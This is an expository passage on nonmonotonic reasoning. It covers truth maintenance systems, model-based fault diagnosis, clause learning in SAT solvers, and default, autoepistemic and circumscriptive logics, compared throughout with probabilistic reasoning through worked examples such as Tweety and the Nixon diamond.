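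Here is one of de Kleer's own examples, with assumptions A to E. The equation x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} and under {B, C, D}. The value x = 1 holds under {A, C} and under {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is a nogood. When the problem solver derives y = 0 from the equation and the value of x, the system combines each environment of the first with each environment of the second:

| | {A, C} | {D, E} |
|---|---|---|
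| {A, B} | {A, B, C} | {A, B, D, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, B, C, D} | {B, C, D, E} |

The system discards {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood, and {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is already enough. The label of y = 0 is therefore {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. To find out whether y = 0 holds under a set of assumptions, the system checks whether they include one of these sets.

In the scheduling example, the problem solver would declare three assumptions, one each for ten o'clock, room 813 and room 801. The booking clash makes {ten, 813} a nogood. The meeting could still be at ten in room 801 or in room 813 at another time, and the problem solver can work out the consequences of each option before choosing one.

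This arrangement postpones the choice, sometimes indefinitely. Mason describes a bird named Opus who is pushed into the Grand Canyon. The system assumes that Opus flies and concludes that he lives. It is then told that he is a penguin, and Mason enters "Opus does not fly" as a second assumption. The two assumptions form a nogood, but "Opus lives" keeps its label because it still follows from the first. Nothing in the records favours the penguin rule over the bird rule. If Mason had made the penguin rule one without exceptions, the first assumption would have been a nogood by itself, and the system would have dropped "Opus lives".

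Labels can also become very large. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, and McAllester points out that de Kleer's system can need exponential time and space to answer a query that propagation answers in linear time. De Kleer had already argued that such cases are hard to construct, because contradictions usually appear in small sets and each rules out many environments at once. He also accepted that his system suited tasks in which the user wants all or most of the solutions, while Doyle's suited those in which one is enough. Mason's group built a program much like de Kleer's for interpreting signals, and it "ran like a snail" until they simplified the records and removed several of the optimisations.

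### Finding the broken component

Fault diagnosis suits de Kleer's system well, and it shows how probability can be used to choose which assumptions to give up, a choice that nogoods leave open. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes the General Diagnostic Engine, a program that assumes each component works, uses the assumption-based system to find contradictions, and ranks the possible faults by probability.

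Their main example has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. M1 multiplies 3 by 2 to give X, M2 multiplies 2 by 3 to give Y, and M3 multiplies 2 by 3 to give Z. A1 adds X and Y to give the output F, and A2 adds Y and Z to give the output G. If everything works, X, Y and Z are all 6, and both outputs are 12, but an engineer measures F as 10 and G as 12.

The prediction that F is 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1 all working. F is 10, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict, meaning a nogood whose assumptions are that these components work. The second conflict is less obvious, because G has the expected value. If M1 and A1 both work, X is 6, and Y must be 4 to make F equal 10. If M3 and A2 also work, Z is 6 and G is 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict.

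A candidate is a set of broken components that accounts for the measurements, so it must include at least one member of every conflict. A1 and M1 are in both conflicts, so either could be the only fault. M2 is only in the first, so it must be paired with A2 or M3 from the second. The four minimal candidates are therefore A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with A2, and M2 with M3. The program reasons only from how the components should behave, so it needs no list of the ways an adder can fail.

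De Kleer and Williams then assume that each component is broken with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that all five work is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and the probability that only A1 is broken is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. After each measurement, Bayes' rule updates these probabilities. The probability of the measured value given a candidate is 1 if the candidate predicts that value and 0 if it predicts another. If the candidate predicts nothing, the probability is 1/16, assuming 16 equally likely values. The logical part of the program thus determines which candidates to rule out, and the failure rates are used to choose among the rest.

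Observing that F is 10 rules out every candidate that predicts 12. The probabilities of the remaining candidates add up to about 0.0297, so the single faults A1, M1 and M2 each have a new probability of 0.0096 / 0.0297, or 0.323.

The program also chooses what to measure next. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. Entropy is 0 when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally probable. For each point in the circuit, the program works out the average entropy that would remain after a measurement there, and it recommends the point with the lowest. It reports this as a cost, where 1 means that the engineer would learn nothing and 0 is ideal. It looks only one measurement ahead, because planning whole sequences would take far too much computation.

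In a simpler circuit, a chain of four identical inverters with a wrong output, the best place to measure is between the second and third inverters, which has a score of 0.31 (lower is better). If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, measuring right after it becomes slightly better.

In the main example, M2 and A2 are both broken. M2 gives 4 instead of 6, and A2 adds 2 too many, so the errors cancel and G looks right.

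| Latest measurement | Most probable explanation | Best next measurement and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fault, 0.951 | F or G, 0.88 |
| F = 10 | A1, M1 or M2, 0.323 each | G, 0.28 |
| G = 12 | A1 or M1, 0.478 each | X, 0.28 |
| X = 6 | A1, 0.942 | Y, 0.90 |
| Y = 4 | M2 with at least one other fault | Z, 0.14 |
| Z = 6 | A2 and M2, 0.970 | None left |

De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one candidate passes a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would be expensive. An engineer who stopped at 0.942 would have replaced A1, which was working. The published figures appear to use a shortcut the article recommends, in which a candidate that predicts nothing gets 1 instead of 1/16. With 1/16, the probability of A1 at that stage would be about 0.996, so the more careful calculation favors the wrong answer even more strongly. The arithmetic is still correct, because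 two faults that cancel are a rare coincidence. The program recovers because it never removed the true candidate, which still had a probability of about 0.01.

The set of candidates only shrinks, since new measurements add conflicts and never cancel old ones. This part of the reasoning is monotonic. Only the ranking changes, with the top candidate going from no fault to A1 and then to A2 with M2.

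The ranking depends on five failure rates and the assumption that components fail independently. De Kleer and Williams say that allowing for linked failures would take far more data. The ranking also depends on a component being either broken or not, regardless of what the engineer prefers. A wish to meet at ten has no failure rate, so a scheduler that has to give up either the time or the room needs to know which one people care about more, and probabilities alone do not show this.

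### From nogoods to learned clauses

Recording the cause of a clash to avoid repeating it is now central to satisfiability solvers, which are programs that look for truth values that satisfy every clause in a set. A nogood such as "not both ten o'clock and room 813" becomes the equivalent clause "not ten o'clock, or not room 813". The solvers also use the propagation on which McAllester built his system. *LangSAT* (2025) dates the full technique, conflict-driven clause learning, to the mid-1990s, and *On the Interplay of Cube Learning and Dependency Schemes in QCDCL* (2025) credits it with revolutionising the field. Engineers in many industries now rely on such solvers for very large problems.

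Suppose a solver is arranging a meeting under these rules. Meeting in room 813 requires Kay, who has the key. If Kay attends, so does her assistant Sam. If Kay attends at ten, Sam must cover the front desk, and he can't do both. The solver assumes that the meeting is at ten, that there will be sandwiches, that somebody will take minutes, and that the room is 813. It follows from the rules that Kay attends, so Sam must both attend and cover the front desk, which is a contradiction.

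The solver traces the clash back to Kay's attendance and the meeting time, and learns the clause "Kay does not attend, or the meeting is not at ten". *Dsat* (2026) gives the exact conditions for such a clause. Propagation must be able to show that the existing clauses imply it, and the current guesses must make every part of it false. In the most useful kind of learned clause, the latest guess makes exactly one part false. Here that part is "Kay does not attend", since the choice of room 813 led to her attending.

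The solver then goes back to the earliest guess that makes all the other parts of the new clause false, which is the guess about ten o'clock. Given that guess, the clause implies that Kay does not attend, which rules out room 813. The clause is more general than a nogood containing ten o'clock and room 813, because it prevents Kay from attending at ten for any reason.

The solver has discarded its guesses about sandwiches and minutes, although they had nothing to do with the clash. Doyle's TMS would have kept them. The solver can discard them because any assignment that satisfies the clauses will do. For the same reason, it doesn't have to work out which guess is best to keep, and it gives up the latest one involved in the clash. According to *G-RRM* (2026), modern solvers such as CaDiCaL 3.0.0 also periodically discard all their current guesses and restart, and they save memory by deleting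 learned clauses that have been of little use.

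## Default rules and extensions

A truth maintenance system treats each statement as a token. If the nodes "the meeting is in room 813 or room 801" and "the meeting is not in room 813" are both believed, the program does not conclude that the meeting is in room 801 unless the problem solver has supplied that inference. Around 1980, several researchers tried to define default reasoning for full logical languages, where ordinary deduction handles such steps. They ran into the same difficulty Doyle had met in his program. A default conclusion depends on the absence of some other belief, and that absence may depend on the default conclusion.

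### An operator for consistency

McDermott and Doyle (1978), in *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, added an operator M to classical logic. "M p" means that p is consistent with everything the reasoner believes. With this operator, the default about Tweety is an ordinary formula:

bird and M flies → flies.

To use the formula, the reasoner needs a way to establish "M flies". Under McDermott and Doyle's rule, it may assert M p whenever it cannot derive not-p. Mott, in *Default non-monotonic logic*, calls this rule deceptively simple because it seems circular. What the reasoner can derive depends on which M-statements it may assert, and that depends on what it can derive.

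McDermott and Doyle dealt with the circularity by defining acceptable sets of beliefs without giving a recipe for building them. Let A be the axioms and let Cn(X) be everything that follows from X in classical logic. A set of beliefs T is a fixed point of A if

T = Cn(A ∪ {M p : not-p is not in T}).

To test whether a set T is a fixed point, one adds "M p" to the axioms for each p whose negation is not in T, derives everything that follows, and checks that the result is T. Suppose the axioms are "bird" and the formula above. If T lacks "not flies", one adds "M flies" to the axioms. The derived set then contains "flies" and still lacks "not flies", so it is a fixed point. If "not flies" is also an axiom, "M flies" is never added and the default has no effect. A statement counts as a conclusion if it is in every fixed point. McDermott and Doyle proved that, for sentences without quantifiers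 such as "all" and "some", an algorithm can always decide whether a statement is a conclusion.

One of the logic's two serious faults is that it allows M p alongside not-p. Classical logic treats "M p" as a new statement with no bearing on p, so a theory with both "M p" and "not-p" as axioms can have a consistent fixed point. The reasoner then believes that the meeting is not on Wednesday and also that a Wednesday meeting is consistent with all its beliefs.

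The other fault is that some reasonable axioms have no fixed point. Suppose the organiser books the large room if nothing rules out Ann's coming ("M p → q"), but the organiser has not booked it ("not-q"). If a set T lacks not-p, then M p is added and q follows, which contradicts not-q, so everything follows, including not-p. If T contains not-p, then M p is not added, and nothing supports not-p. Either way, T is not a fixed point. Since a conclusion is a statement that belongs to every fixed point, and here there are none, every statement counts as a conclusion.

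### Reasoning about one's own beliefs

McDermott responded in a 1982 paper by replacing classical logic in the definition with stronger modal logics, which have rules for operators like M. In these logics, L p means "the reasoner believes p" and is shorthand for "not M not-p". A rule called necessitation allows the reasoner to derive L p once it has derived p. A reasoner that derives not-p can therefore derive L not-p, which contradicts M p, so not-p and M p can no longer belong to the same consistent set.

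According to Marek, Shvarts and Truszczyński in *Modal nonmonotonic logics*, McDermott's construction becomes monotonic if the underlying logic is strengthened to S5, a standard modal logic, because its conclusions are then exactly those of ordinary S5. This is caused by two principles of S5, that whatever the reasoner believes is true and that if it does not believe p, it believes that it does not believe p.

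Suppose a proposed set of beliefs contains p for no reason. The set also contains L p and is consistent, so it lacks "not L p". The fixed-point test therefore adds a statement that the reasoner does not believe "not L p". L p follows by the principle about unbelieved statements, and p follows by the principle that beliefs are true, so p can be derived just because the set already contained it. Any consistent set that contains the axioms and correctly records its own contents therefore passes the test. The only statements common to all these sets are those S5 could prove without any defaults.

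Moore (1983), in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, took the subject to be an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs, and named the result autoepistemic logic. The agent is fully aware of what it believes and of what it does not:

T = Cn(A ∪ {L p : p is in T} ∪ {not L p : p is not in T}).

A set that satisfies this equation is called a stable expansion. A consistent expansion cannot contain both M p and not-p, because a set containing not-p also contains L not-p, which contradicts M p. Marek and colleagues note that the consistent expansions are those McDermott's construction gives with K45, a modal logic that has introspection principles like those of S5 but does not assume that beliefs are true. Dropping that assumption blocks the argument in which p supported itself. The example of the large room still has no solution, and neither does the axiom "not L p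 → p", under which p holds if the agent does not believe it.

Moore's definition also allows some beliefs without independent support. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński consider the single axiom "L p → p" in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*. This axiom has two expansions, and in one of them the agent believes p only because it believes p. Doyle's requirement of well-founded support excludes the corresponding case.

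### Reiter's rules

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, kept defaults separate from statements and treated them as rules of inference with an extra condition. A default has the form

A : B / C,

where A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the conclusion. If the reasoner believes A, and B is consistent with its beliefs, it may conclude C. Reiter's "justification" has nothing to do with a justification in a TMS, and Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, also use the clearer name "consistency condition". A default may have several of these conditions, or no prerequisite, as in ": B / C". When B and C are the same, the default is normal. "Birds usually fly" becomes the normal default "bird : flies / flies".

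A default theory consists of a set W of facts and a set D of defaults, and an extension is one complete set of beliefs that they permit. An extension should contain W, everything that follows from its members in classical logic, and the conclusion of every default that applies. Even the smallest sets that meet these conditions can contain beliefs that nothing in the theory supports. Suppose W is empty and the only default is ": a / b", which concludes b if a is consistent with the extension. The classical consequences of "not-a" meet every condition, because a is inconsistent with them and the default does not apply. No smaller set meets the conditions, because without not-a the default would apply and require b.

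Reiter's solution was to use one set for testing consistency and to build another from the facts. Given any set S, the construction has two steps:

1. Discard every default with a consistency condition that S contradicts. Strip the conditions from the rest, leaving ordinary rules of the form "from A, infer C".
2. Starting from W, derive everything possible with classical logic and these rules. Call the result Γ(S).

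A set E is an extension if Γ(E) = E. The second step gives every belief a chain of support that starts from the facts, which rules out the arbitrary "not-a".

Brewka and colleagues give an example in which the only fact is that Jones is a professor and the only default is "professor : teaches / teaches". Reiter proved that every extension consists of the consequences of the facts together with the conclusions of some of the defaults, so there are only two candidates. The first contains only the consequences of "Jones is a professor". Teaching is consistent with this set, so the default applies and Γ adds "Jones teaches". The result differs from the candidate, which is therefore not an extension. The second candidate contains the consequences of both "Jones is a professor" and "Jones teaches". Γ returns it unchanged, so it is the only extension.

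If we add the facts that Jones chairs the department and that no chair teaches, the candidate that includes "Jones teaches" becomes inconsistent. Nothing is consistent with it, so the default does not apply and Γ returns only the consequences of the facts. The other candidate contains "Jones does not teach", which also blocks the default, and Γ returns it unchanged. The theory again has one extension, in which Jones does not teach.

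Some theories have no extension. The default ": not-a / a" can prevent one because its conclusion contradicts the assumption that lets it apply, much as a node on its own out-list undermines its own justification. If all the defaults are normal, at least one extension always exists, and it can be built by going through the defaults in some order and adding each conclusion that is consistent with the beliefs so far. Different orders may lead to different extensions. Adding another normal default never destroys an extension, though it may enlarge one. Witold Łukaszewicz's variant of default logic guarantees an extension for every theory by blocking any default whose conclusion would contradict the consistency condition of a default already applied.

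Reasoning in this logic is computationally hard. With quantifiers, no algorithm can confirm every conclusion that follows, although classical logic has such algorithms. Without quantifiers the problem is decidable, but Brewka and colleagues explain that it would remain as hard as NP-complete problems even if a program could perform any classical deduction in one step. The remaining difficulty is the search for a suitable set of defaults, which also makes it hard to find a legal state in a TMS.

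### From a justification to a default

A support-list justification translates directly into a Reiter default. The in-list becomes the prerequisite, the consequent becomes the conclusion, and the negation of each out-list node becomes a consistency condition. In the table, "grounded" stands for the node "Tweety does not fly".

| System | "Tweety flies" as a default |
|---|---|
| Doyle's TMS | ({bird}, {grounded}, flies) |
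| Reiter's default logic | bird : not grounded / flies |
| Answer set programming | flies ← bird, not grounded |
| Moore's autoepistemic logic | L bird and not L grounded → flies |

The extensions of the translated theory match the legal states of the original justifications. Reiter's first step checks the out-lists against the finished set of beliefs, and his second step builds each belief up from the facts, just as Doyle requires a finite argument for each node. Marek and colleagues report that McDermott's construction captures both default logic and ordinary truth maintenance when it starts from N, a very weak modal logic with necessitation and no axioms about L. The same construction gives the stable models of logic programs, which are the answer sets of programs like the one in the table. Elkan's identification of legal states with answer sets is therefore one of several equivalences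 among systems designed for different purposes.

Autoepistemic logic matches less closely. In 1988 Kurt Konolige proposed the translation in the last row and argued that it preserved extensions, but it was only partly correct. For a node p whose only justification is ({p}, {}, p), Doyle's system and Reiter's logic both leave p out. The translation is "L p → p", which has an additional expansion containing p. In 1995 Georg Gottlob found a correct translation and proved that no correct translation can be modular, that is, convert each default without regard to the others. Denecker and colleagues later showed that the mismatch came from the definitions of an acceptable belief set. Each logic admits several, some of which permit self-support, and Konolige's translation works if both logics use the same kind.

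The translation from a TMS treats "grounded" as a separate token. Replacing it with the actual negation of "flies" turns the default into "bird : flies / flies", which is Reiter's normal default. The two systems then give different results when there are unconditional reasons both for and against flying, such as a friend's report that Tweety flies and a strict rule that penguins do not. Doyle's program labels both nodes "in". In default logic the facts are inconsistent, so every statement follows, including unrelated ones.

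### Two extensions for Nixon

Normal defaults avoid the problem of missing extensions, but they can produce too many. Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo gave the best-known example in 1981. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. By default Quakers are pacifists, and by default Republicans are not:

Quaker : pacifist / pacifist

Republican : not pacifist / not pacifist

This theory, known as the Nixon diamond, has exactly two extensions. A candidate extension that contains "pacifist" blocks the Republican default, and the Quaker default supplies "pacifist", so Γ returns the candidate. A candidate with "not pacifist" passes in the same way, with the two defaults swapped. A candidate with neither fails because both defaults apply, and a candidate with both fails because it is inconsistent, so neither default applies.

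A sceptical reasoner concludes only what every extension contains, so it has no view on whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner concludes whatever at least one extension contains, which here includes both "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist", although neither extension contains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading credulous conclusions as beliefs a rational reasoner may hold and sceptical ones as beliefs it must hold. Credulous conclusions are useful for laying out options before a choice, and sceptical ones for acting on settled beliefs. Doyle's TMS follows neither policy, since it holds a single extension.

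Denecker and colleagues doubt that either extension is rational. In their version, most Quakers are doves, most Republicans are hawks, and some people are neither. At least one of the two defaults must fail for Nixon, and both may, yet Reiter's definition forces every extension to apply one of them. A reasoner with degrees of belief could keep open the possibilities that Nixon is a dove, a hawk, or neither, but would need figures for how strongly being a Quaker and being a Republican each count as evidence, which the defaults do not provide.

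The sceptical policy does not fully avoid this difficulty. Suppose that hawks and doves are both usually politically active. Nixon is then politically active in both extensions, so the sceptic concludes that he is, although the two arguments for this contradict each other. If Nixon was neither a hawk nor a dove, both arguments fail. This is known as a floating conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Horty holds that such conclusions are acceptable when drawing conclusions is valuable and mistakes do little harm, but not when mistakes become more harmful. This is sensible, but default logic contains no information about how harmful a mistake would be. Unwanted extra extensions also cause the Yale shooting problem, a well-known puzzle about predicting events over time.

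### Preferring the more specific rule

Given the defaults "bird : flies / flies" and "penguin : not flies / not flies", and the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that all penguins are birds, Reiter's definition also gives two extensions, because each default can block the other. But the penguin default should clearly take priority, because penguins are a particular kind of bird. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) builds this specificity principle into a formal account of defaults by preferring the most specific explanation.

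The principle holds in degrees of belief without any extra rule. On the island of 1,000 birds, the general figure for birds drops out once the reasoner conditions on Tweety's being a penguin. In default logic, the author of the theory has to add the preference. One way is to name the exception in the consistency condition:

bird : flies and not penguin / flies.

Once Tweety is known to be a penguin, the condition fails and only the penguin default applies. This works, but the expert who writes the rules must edit the rule for birds whenever a new kind of exception turns up. Denecker and colleagues regard this as a considerable burden.

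The alternative is to leave the defaults unchanged and rank them. Specificity ranks them when one class lies wholly inside another. Some theorists also apply it when one class only usually lies inside another. For example, students are usually adults, adults usually have jobs and students usually do not, so a student probably has no job. Rankings can also come from the reliability of the source or, in law, from the principles that a higher law overrides a lower one and a later law overrides an earlier one.

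Ranking the rules does not settle how to combine them. Suppose a new employee has three instructions. The supervisor, who has the lowest rank, asks her to work late. The manager tells her not to use the car park. The director, who outranks both, requires anyone who works late to use the car park. If she always follows the highest-ranked instruction that currently applies, she starts with the manager's, because the director's does not apply until she has agreed to work late. She then accepts the supervisor's instruction, but the car park is already ruled out, so she disobeys the director. Brewka and Thomas Eiter argued that in cases of this form one should work late and use the car park. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub replied that such rules are incoherent, and Horty disputed this, reading the rules as conditional commands. The disagreement has lasted because ranking the individual rules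 does not by itself rank the results.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's circumscription expresses defaults as ordinary statements, such as "all birds that are not abnormal fly", instead of special rules of inference. It then adds an axiom that as few things as possible are abnormal. If A(P) is a statement about a property P, the circumscription of P in A is A(P) ∧ ¬∃Q [A(Q) ∧ Q < P], where Q < P means that everything with property Q has property P but not the reverse. The formula says that P satisfies the statement and no narrower property does. If Tweety is a bird and nothing more is known, nothing has to be abnormal, so Tweety flies. If Tweety cannot fly, Tweety must be abnormal and the conclusion no longer follows. For Nixon, with separate kinds of abnormality for Quakers and Republicans, there are two ways to minimize exceptions. Circumscription is sceptical and draws only the conclusions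 that hold in both. Because the axiom quantifies over properties as well as objects, it belongs to second-order logic, where no proof procedure can find every valid conclusion.

### Adding a conclusion to the facts

A logic of defaults has to give up monotonicity, but it could keep a weaker property called cautious monotony. If a reasoner can conclude both φ and ψ from some premises, cautious monotony requires that it can still conclude ψ after adding φ to the premises. Learning that an expected statement is true should not disturb the other expectations. Cautious monotony is one of the rules of System P, which many theories of defaults share, and researchers commonly treat it as a basic requirement. Sceptical reasoning in Reiter's default logic violates it.

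The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two defaults and no facts:

: p / p

p or q : not-p / not-p

The default for not-p cannot apply until the reasoner has derived "p or q", which it can do only by first concluding p from the other default. Not-p is then inconsistent with its beliefs. The only extension is the set of consequences of p, which contains both p and "p or q".

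Adding "p or q" to the facts lets the default for not-p apply without first deriving p. If the reasoner applies that default first, it concludes not-p, which blocks the default for p, and q then follows from "p or q". The theory now has a second extension, consisting of the consequences of not-p and q. Because this extension does not contain p, the sceptical reasoner gives up p after being told "p or q", which it already believed.

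The same failure occurs with Doyle's justifications. Suppose a program assumes that a professor is at work unless it has reason to think otherwise, and so infers that her office light is on. It also has a rule that if the light is on and the belief that she is at work is out, she has gone home, because the cleaner has usually turned the light on.

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| The professor is at work | none | The professor has gone home |
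| The light is on | The professor is at work | none |
| The professor has gone home | The light is on | The professor is at work |

In the only legal state, "at work" and "light on" are both in. If someone then sees the light and enters "light on" as a premise, there is a second legal state, in which the professor has gone home. Doyle's running program would stay in the first state, because "light on" is already in. But a program that started again from the same records could settle on either state.

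A probabilistic reasoner's belief is much steadier. If the reasoner assigns a probability of 0.95 to the professor being at work and 0.95 to the light being on, the probability that both are true is at least 0.90. After learning that the light is on, the reasoner assigns a probability of at least 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, to her being at work. Confirming an expected statement can therefore lower the probability of another only slightly.

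One repair is to record the assumptions behind each conclusion. Brewka and colleagues describe a cumulative version of default logic in which each belief pairs a statement with the consistency conditions used to derive it. In the example with p and q, the reasoner would then add "p or q" together with the condition p. The default for not-p conflicts with that condition, so p survives. A TMS already keeps such records, and the trouble with the professor's light arises only when someone enters an observation that doesn't depend on the original assumption. It is less clear whether the observation *should* open up a new possibility. The light is some evidence for the cleaner, but the rules have no way to weigh it.

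### Usually and unless

The logics differ in detail, but they all read "most birds fly" as a rule about absent information. If something is a bird and nothing known indicates that it does not fly, then it flies. Moore pointed out that this rule and "most birds fly" are different statements, and Denecker and colleagues argue that either can be true when the other is false. On an island where 95 per cent of birds fly, "most birds fly" is true. But if the reasoner has overlooked one bird with a broken wing, the rule is false, because that bird does not fly and nothing known indicates this. Conversely, on an island where few birds fly, the rule would be true for a reasoner who had a complete list of the flightless ones.

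Default rules can fail to support a reasonable conclusion when the reasoner knows only that one of two cases holds. Suppose that most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, nobody belongs to both groups, and Boris belongs to one of them. It is reasonable to expect his hair to be blond or black. In default logic, however, neither rule applies, because the reasoner cannot establish which group he belongs to, and the expert would have to write a third default for the combined case. With degrees of belief, no extra rule is needed. If 95 per cent of each group have the expected colour, the probability that Boris's hair is blond or black is a weighted average of two numbers that are both at least 0.95, so it is also at least 0.95.

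Denecker and colleagues conclude that Reiter's logic is a good account of reasoning about one's own information. It suits conventions and policies particularly well. If a customs database records nationality only for passengers who are not American, a missing entry means that the passenger is American. A department may have a policy of meeting on Wednesdays at noon unless it has announced another time. Neither rule is a claim about what happens in most cases, so a probability would be an odd way to express it.

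### Israel's objection

In 1980 Israel charged that the field had confused proof with belief. The charge rests on an argument about modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Israel accepted it as a rule of proof but, in the central passage, quoted in Loui's *Real Rules of Inference* (1986), called believing q whenever one believes the two premises "one lousy policy". One may have overwhelming reasons to reject q, and it would then be better to give up one of the premises. Logic shows that one cannot consistently believe both premises and reject q, but it does not determine which of these three positions to abandon. Israel thought that no new kind of logic would settle this either, and advised AI researchers to read the philosophy of science.

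Loui thought the advice was right and the complaint somewhat overstated. When someone discovers a proof of q from things they believe, it is usually an excellent idea to believe q. Loui thought the missing piece was an acceptance rule, which specifies when evidence is good enough to treat a statement as settled for now. The reasoner can then work out what is acceptable on its present evidence and on slightly more evidence. It should withdraw any conclusion that is on the first list but not the second. This makes non-monotonic inference a by-product of ordinary inductive reasoning. Loui added that epistemologists could not see why AI researchers believed there were worthwhile non-monotonic inferences beyond those that induction allows.

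The logicians had a partial defence, because they had not claimed that defaults proved anything about the world. Reiter described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations might overturn, and McDermott and Doyle wanted to model the beliefs of a program working with incomplete information. Moore went further by reading a default as a premise such as "birds fly unless I believe otherwise". The conclusion that Tweety flies then follows strictly from that premise and an accurate account of what I believe. If Tweety doesn't fly, the premise is false, but the reasoning has not confused proof with belief. However, the reasoner has to defend a premise much stronger than "most birds fly".

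None of this addresses the part of Israel's objection about giving up premises. An extension specifies what to believe when the facts and defaults are fixed. If the facts include p, "if p then q" and not-q, every statement follows under Reiter's definition, which includes no way to choose which fact to give up. Doyle's backtracking handles a version of Israel's case, since a program that derives an unwanted q can give up an assumption behind it, but it can't give up a premise.

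Perlis extended one of Israel's ideas in 1986, arguing that some natural requirements on default reasoners lead to inconsistent beliefs, so any account of common sense must deal with inconsistency. He also argued that under weaker assumptions circumscription, default logic and McDermott and Doyle's logic fail to reach ordinary default conclusions. The island shows how this can happen in default logic. Suppose the reasoner applies "birds usually fly" to each of the 1,000 birds and then learns that at least one of them cannot fly, but not which one. Almost anyone who says "usually" already accepts that there is such an exception. There are now 1,000 extensions, each with a different bird as the only exception, so the sceptical reasoner can no longer conclude that Tweety, or any other particular bird, flies.

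## Conditioning on conflicting evidence

For a probabilistic reasoner, learning that at least one of the island's 1,000 birds cannot fly leaves the probability that Tweety flies at 0.95, because the table of counts already includes 50 flightless birds. Evidence that makes a default reasoner withdraw a conclusion usually makes a probabilistic reasoner lower the conclusion's probability, by an amount that depends on figures the default reasoner does not need.

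### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds on a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Dividing the odds by the odds plus 1 gives the probability again, here 4/5.

Odds are convenient for combining evidence because they remove a term from Bayes' rule. If we write the rule once for h and once for not-h and divide the first by the second, P(e) cancels:

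P(h | e) / P(not-h | e) = [P(h) / P(not-h)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | not-h)].

The left side is the new odds on h. The right side is the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if h is true divided by its probability if h is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. On the island, the odds that a bird is a penguin are 20/980, or 1/49. All penguins are flightless, as are 30 of the 980 other birds, so the likelihood ratio for being flightless is 980/30. Multiplying gives odds of 2/3, or a probability of 0.4, as before.

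A second piece of evidence, f, multiplies the odds again, by P(f | h and e) / P(f | not-h and e). Both probabilities are conditional on e because f may depend on it. If a second witness to an accident only repeats what the first one said, the second report would follow the first whether or not there was an accident, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The e can be dropped from both probabilities if e and f are independent given h and also independent given not-h. In that case, for someone who already knows whether h is true, learning e does not change the probability of f. This may be nearly true for two people who watched from different windows and never spoke.

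### The Nixon diamond in numbers

Suppose that 0.9 of Quakers and 0.2 of Republicans are pacifists, and that the proportion in the whole population, the base rate, is 0.3. The odds on pacifism are then 3/7 for a random member of the population, 9 for a Quaker and 1/4 for a Republican. The likelihood ratio for being a Quaker must be 21, since 3/7 × 21 = 9, and the ratio for being a Republican must be 7/12, since 3/7 × 7/12 = 1/4. If being a Quaker and being a Republican are independent given whether a person is a pacifist, the odds for Nixon are

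3/7 × 21 × 7/12 = 5.25,

and the probability that he is a pacifist is 5.25/6.25, or 0.84. Learning his party has lowered the figure for a Quaker from 0.9 to 0.84.

If the other figures stay the same, a higher base rate lowers the answer, an effect that is easy to get backwards. If half the population were pacifists, the answer would fall to 0.69, because a Quaker's 0.9 would be less far above the average and a Republican's 0.2 would be further below it. With a base rate of 0.2, being a Republican would be no evidence either way, and the answer would be the Quaker's 0.9.

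The independence assumption matters much more. The example is an imaginary town of 100,000 people that matches all three of the original figures. The last three rows are alternative guesses about the people who are both Quakers and Republicans.

| | Pacifists | Not pacifists | Proportion of pacifists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 30,000 | 70,000 | 0.3 |
| Quakers | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Republicans | 7,000 | 28,000 | 0.2 |
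| Both, if independent | 21 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Both, if the party attracts mostly hawkish Quakers | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Both, if it attracts only hawkish Quakers | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the town, 7,000 of the 30,000 pacifists and 28,000 of the 70,000 others are Republicans. Independence gives 21 and 4 by applying the same proportions to the Quakers, but it doesn't follow from the first three rows. The proportion of pacifists among Quaker Republicans could be anything from 0 to 1, and a Quaker who joins a hawkish party could plausibly be an unusual Quaker.

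Pollock argues in *Defeasible Reasoning* that, in most cases, the probability axioms only set upper and lower bounds on the probability a reasoner wants. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, similarly object that results in probabilistic networks rely heavily on independence assumptions and on precise numbers that experts may not have. One remedy they discuss is to work with a range of values. For Nixon, without the independence assumption, the range runs from 0 to 1, which is as uninformative as the sceptical reasoner's refusal to draw a conclusion.

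The two extensions of default logic and the figure of 0.84 are therefore answers to different problems. The default reasoner has two rules and no information about how they interact, while the probabilist has two proportions, a base rate and an assumption about how the proportions interact. Without that assumption, the probabilist couldn't reach a single answer either.

*Defeasible Conditionalization* addresses the more general difficulty that conditioning requires a prior probability given *all* of one's evidence, which may not be available. It proposes a rule that lets a reasoner condition on only part of the evidence. In Nixon's case that part could be "Quaker", which gives a probability of 0.9, or "Republican", which gives 0.2. Unless there is a reason to favour one of them, the reasoner again has two conflicting defaults.

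### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

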